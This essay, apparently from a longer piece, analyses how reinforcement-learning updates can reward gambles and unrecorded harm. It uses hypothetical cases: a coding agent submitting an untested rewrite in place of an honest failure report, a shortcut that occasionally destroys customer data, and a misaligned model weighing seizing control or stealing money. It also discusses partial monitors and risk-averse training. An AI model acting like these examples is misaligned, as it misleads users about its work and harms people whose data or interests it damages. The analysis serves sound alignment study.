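The plain policy gradient avoids the bias towards rare successes, but it still reinforces some gambles. Training that followed its exact average would favour any action that earns more on average than the policy otherwise earns from that point on. A reckless action meets this condition when the alternatives are bad enough.

### A long shot near failure

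Suppose the coding agent has one submission left and its program still fails the tests. It can honestly report that it couldn't solve the task, which earns 0, or submit an untested rewrite, which has a 5% chance of passing and earning 1. If it chooses the rewrite 20% of the time, its average reward from here is 0.01. The rewrite's advantage is +0.04 and the honest report's is −0.01, so the exact update raises the rewrite's logit by 0.008. At a learning rate of 1, about 400 exact updates raise the rewrite's probability from 20% to 90%.

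If the baseline were the whole task's average reward of 0.54, both choices would have negative advantages, but the average update would be the same.

Cancellation still works here. The rewrite's successes don't count as lucky, because an honest report never succeeds. Earlier in the task, when careful work would succeed 60% of the time, the same training strongly discourages a 5% long shot. The agent therefore learns to be careful while it is likely to succeed and to gamble once it is likely to fail. Similarly, an ice hockey team one goal behind may replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one.

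Making the learner risk-averse wouldn't help, because the problem is the reward, which is 0 for both an honest report and a failed rewrite. A successful rewrite earns 1, so rewriting never does worse than reporting. Any learner that prefers more reward to less will choose to rewrite, however cautious it is.

Limited resources can create similar incentives. Suppose an agent has $4 left for computing and needs $8 to finish. Betting the $4 on a coin toss that doubles it or loses it gives a 50% chance of finishing, while keeping the money gives none. If the agent already had $8, it would not make the bet. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses agents that must stop when their resources run out, and finds that this threat can make an agent seek or avoid risk in ways that conflict with the goals of the person it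 works for.

### Charging for failure or paying for honesty

A trainer can remove the incentive by making failed attempts cost something or by giving credit for honest reports. Write q for the long shot's chance of success, L for the cost of a failed attempt and c for the credit. The long shot earns q − (1 − q)L on average, so training favours it when

q > (c + L)/(1 + L).

The table shows this break-even point for several scoring rules, along with the average update to the logit of the 5% long shot.

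| Cost of a failed attempt | Credit for an honest report | Break-even success rate | Update for the 5% long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | +0.008 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 20% | −0.030 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 25% | −0.032 |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | −0.144 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | −0.072 |
| 3 | 0 | 75% | −0.448 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 75% | −0.112 |

A penalty above about 0.053 or a credit above 0.05 is enough to make training discourage the long shot. A penalty and a credit with the same break-even point create the same incentive, but the penalty produces larger updates. Either one adds a third possible reward, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation can distort the average update again.

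A high break-even point can also discourage useful work. If the break-even point is 75%, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time and can't tell which attempts worked should never submit anything. If the agent can test its work before submitting, it loses nothing by trying, because it can still report failure instead.

The same incentive applies to answering questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) considers graders that give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". It proves that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. The deduction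 is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%.

These benchmarks test models rather than train them, but a trainer who rewards only correct answers uses the same scoring rule. Benchmarks also affect training indirectly. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), points out that developers use the scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, and it did better than o4-mini when the questions included the scoring rules for errors and abstentions.

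The 2026 paper also tested a simple safeguard on four frontier models. Each model answered a question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. Over 4,326 questions, this reduced wrong answers for every model but also reduced accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the safeguard.

### Harm that the reward leaves out

The update penalizes a failure only if the failure lowers the reward. Suppose a shortcut raises the coding agent's success rate from 60% to 62%, but once in 1,000 runs it also destroys customer data. The tests still pass in that run, so it receives a reward of 1. If the agent takes the shortcut 20% of the time, the exact update raises the shortcut's logit by 0.0032.

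If the reward counted each loss of data as −100, the average reward would be 0.52 with the shortcut and 0.60 without it, and the update would be −0.0128. The shortcut is a bad choice whenever losing the data is more than 20 times as bad as a success is good. But the training reward doesn't include the damage, so a successful run that destroys data reinforces the shortcut as much as any other success does. Larger groups only make the estimate of the shortcut's benefit more precise.

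Detecting only some of the damage helps if the penalty is large enough to make up for the missed cases. If a monitor detects one loss in ten, the penalty has to be 1,000 instead of 100 to have the same average effect. But GRPO limits each rollout's advantage, which would remove most of the effect of such a large penalty.

### Harm too rare for training to sample

Suppose the reward does record the damage, but the damage is very rare. If it happens with probability h each time the agent takes the shortcut, a training run that uses the shortcut N times has a (1 − h)^N chance of never encountering it. The table shows this chance for different values of h.

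| Uses of the shortcut in training | Damage once in 1,000 | Once in 10,000 | Once in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 10,000 | below 0.01% | 37% | 90% |

Most training runs contain no instance of the damage if the expected number per run is below about 0.7. Only rollouts that take the shortcut count toward that number, and a run with 100,000 rollouts may include only 1,000 of them.

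The average update is still unbiased, because the few runs that encounter the damage receive a very large penalty. Suppose the damage happens once in 10,000 uses and reduces the reward by 1,000, which lowers the shortcut's average value by 0.1. In about 90% of training runs with 1,000 uses, the damage never happens, and only the shortcut's benefit of 0.02 affects the reward. If a developer releases the model from one of those runs and it takes the shortcut a million times a day, it will cause the damage about 100 times a day.

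A clean training record therefore gives limited reassurance. If 1,000 uses of the shortcut cause no damage, the true rate of damage could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Trainers can also estimate how often new kinds of damage will appear. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses an idea from Alan Turing, that the chance of encountering something new is roughly the share of observations whose kind has appeared exactly once. If 10,000 rollouts include 12 kinds of damage that each occurred once, about 0.12% of further rollouts should produce a new kind.

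It can be easier to penalize a common step that leads to the damage than to penalize the damage itself. Suppose 1 in 20 uses of the shortcut leaves the data without a backup, and 1 in 50 of those cases ends in data loss. Penalizing every missing backup by 2 has the same average effect as penalizing every data loss by 100. But a run with 100 uses of the shortcut has only a 0.6% chance of never encountering the backup penalty, compared with a 90% chance of never encountering the data loss penalty. This requires the trainer to know in advance which steps are dangerous.

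### Whether the model adopts the objective

A risk-neutral update doesn't have to produce a model that makes risk-neutral decisions. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, which doesn't necessarily produce a model that aims at reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly pursue other things. Training that selects for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training task is the only red object, a model could learn to seek red objects.

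Training could similarly produce a model that calculates its expected score when it is close to failing, or one that has learned to try anything when it is stuck. Both would submit the untested rewrite. If a user said that the penalty for a failed submission would equal the reward for a successful one, the first model would stop submitting answers with a 5% chance of success, and the second might continue. Tests that state the penalty for errors, as Kalai and colleagues propose, could help distinguish the two.

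In the comments on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano doubts that a model would learn to value completing the task instead of earning reward, unless the two coincided perfectly in training. Lukas Finnveden adds that a model trained on human ratings can nearly always do slightly better by working out what the rater will reward. Steve Byrnes replies that other pressures in training could still favour a model that pursues the task.

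Whether a model aims at its recorded score or has learned a narrower habit matters little for choices that come up often in training, because the update reinforces the gamble whatever reasoning produced it. It matters more for unfamiliar choices, where a model that aims at its score would gamble wherever that raised the score, even if that caused harm the score didn't record. A model with a narrower habit might gamble only in situations like those in training.

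### Training a different attitude to risk

A risk-neutral update can also train a model to avoid risk in something other than reward, such as money. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Thornley and MacAskill, recommends training models as if the value of w dollars were

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

Each extra dollar is then worth less than the one before, and no amount of money is worth more than 1. Suppose a trainer uses this value as the reward. A guaranteed $40 earns a reward of 0.330, while a 50% chance of $100 earns 0.316 on average. A learner that maximizes average reward therefore takes the $40, although the gamble pays $50 on average.

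The proposal is mainly a safeguard against models with goals their developers didn't intend. If such a model were risk-neutral about resources and had a 50% chance of seizing control of everything, only an offer of more than half of everything would persuade it to cooperate. With the function above, it would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to that 50% chance of everything. But too much caution would also be dangerous, because an extremely risk-averse model might prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to working for a 51% chance of $394.

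Forethought also suggests combining this with ordinary reinforcement learning. The developer would pay the model real money for its performance and set the payments so that their value to a risk-averse model rose linearly with the reward. With the function above, a reward of 0.5 could pay $69 and a reward of 0.9 could pay $230. The same training could then teach both the task and the attitude to risk. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that caution learned from small gambles might not carry over to extremely large ones.

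In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to teach risk aversion without outcome rewards. They gave a copy of each model a written description of a risk-averse character, then trained the original to match the copy's probabilities on open-ended decisions. On choices between gambles, two Gemma models nearly matched their instructed copies, while two Qwen models improved much less. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on gambles near the intended break-even point. Dhoot and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which supervised training on small gambles carried over only partly to much larger ones.

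### Measurements of risk-taking

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, come closest to measuring how reinforcement learning changes risk-taking. They asked 20 language models to choose between gambles, using three basic pairs with varied wording and presentation, and compared the choices with those of a chooser that always maximizes average payoff. The correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for leading reasoning models, below 0.5 for leading conversational models, and 0.14 for 360 human participants.

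This fits what a risk-neutral update would teach, but reinforcement learning may not be the cause. Checkpoints saved after each training stage, available for some open models, showed no systematic effect of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The researchers suggest the difference comes mainly from earlier supervised training. That training could still pass on the effects of reinforcement learning if other reasoning models wrote the examples.

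Reasoning models did not consistently seek more risk than conversational ones. On a fitted scale where 1 is neutral and higher values mean more risk-seeking, the reasoning version of Olmo-3-7B scored 1.33 and the conversational version 0.88 when the prompt stated the odds. When the prompt showed past outcomes instead, the reasoning version scored 0.73 and the conversational version 1.25. The paper advises caution in interpreting these fitted values.

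In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave models a 13-question survey of financial risk tolerance (higher scores mean more tolerance). Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 26.92 before instruction training to 22.72 after it, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 27.76 to 25.64. All four scores count as average for people. The instruction-trained versions went through several kinds of training, so these small declines can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

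*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) compared successive generations of models. Each model chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a certain amount, and the study measured how large the certain amount had to be before the model switched to it from the gamble. A risk-neutral model switches at about 9.5, because the certain amounts were whole numbers of tokens. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Newer models seem to calculate the average payoff and choose accordingly, which also makes their choices more consistent.

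The trend isn't universal. Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.10 when choosing for itself and at 7.98 when choosing for a person, while GPT-5.6 switched at 9.50 in both cases. GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral when gambles were worth $10 on average, but gave up about 8% of the average payoff to avoid risk when they were worth $10 million.

These changes between generations could come from many parts of training, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that choices between lotteries may not predict how agents behave. The gambles they tested also had even odds, unlike the 5% long shot. Risk neutrality on such a test isn't evidence that a model will avoid gambling when it is close to failing. If only the recorded score counts, a model that maximizes average payoff will submit the untested rewrite.
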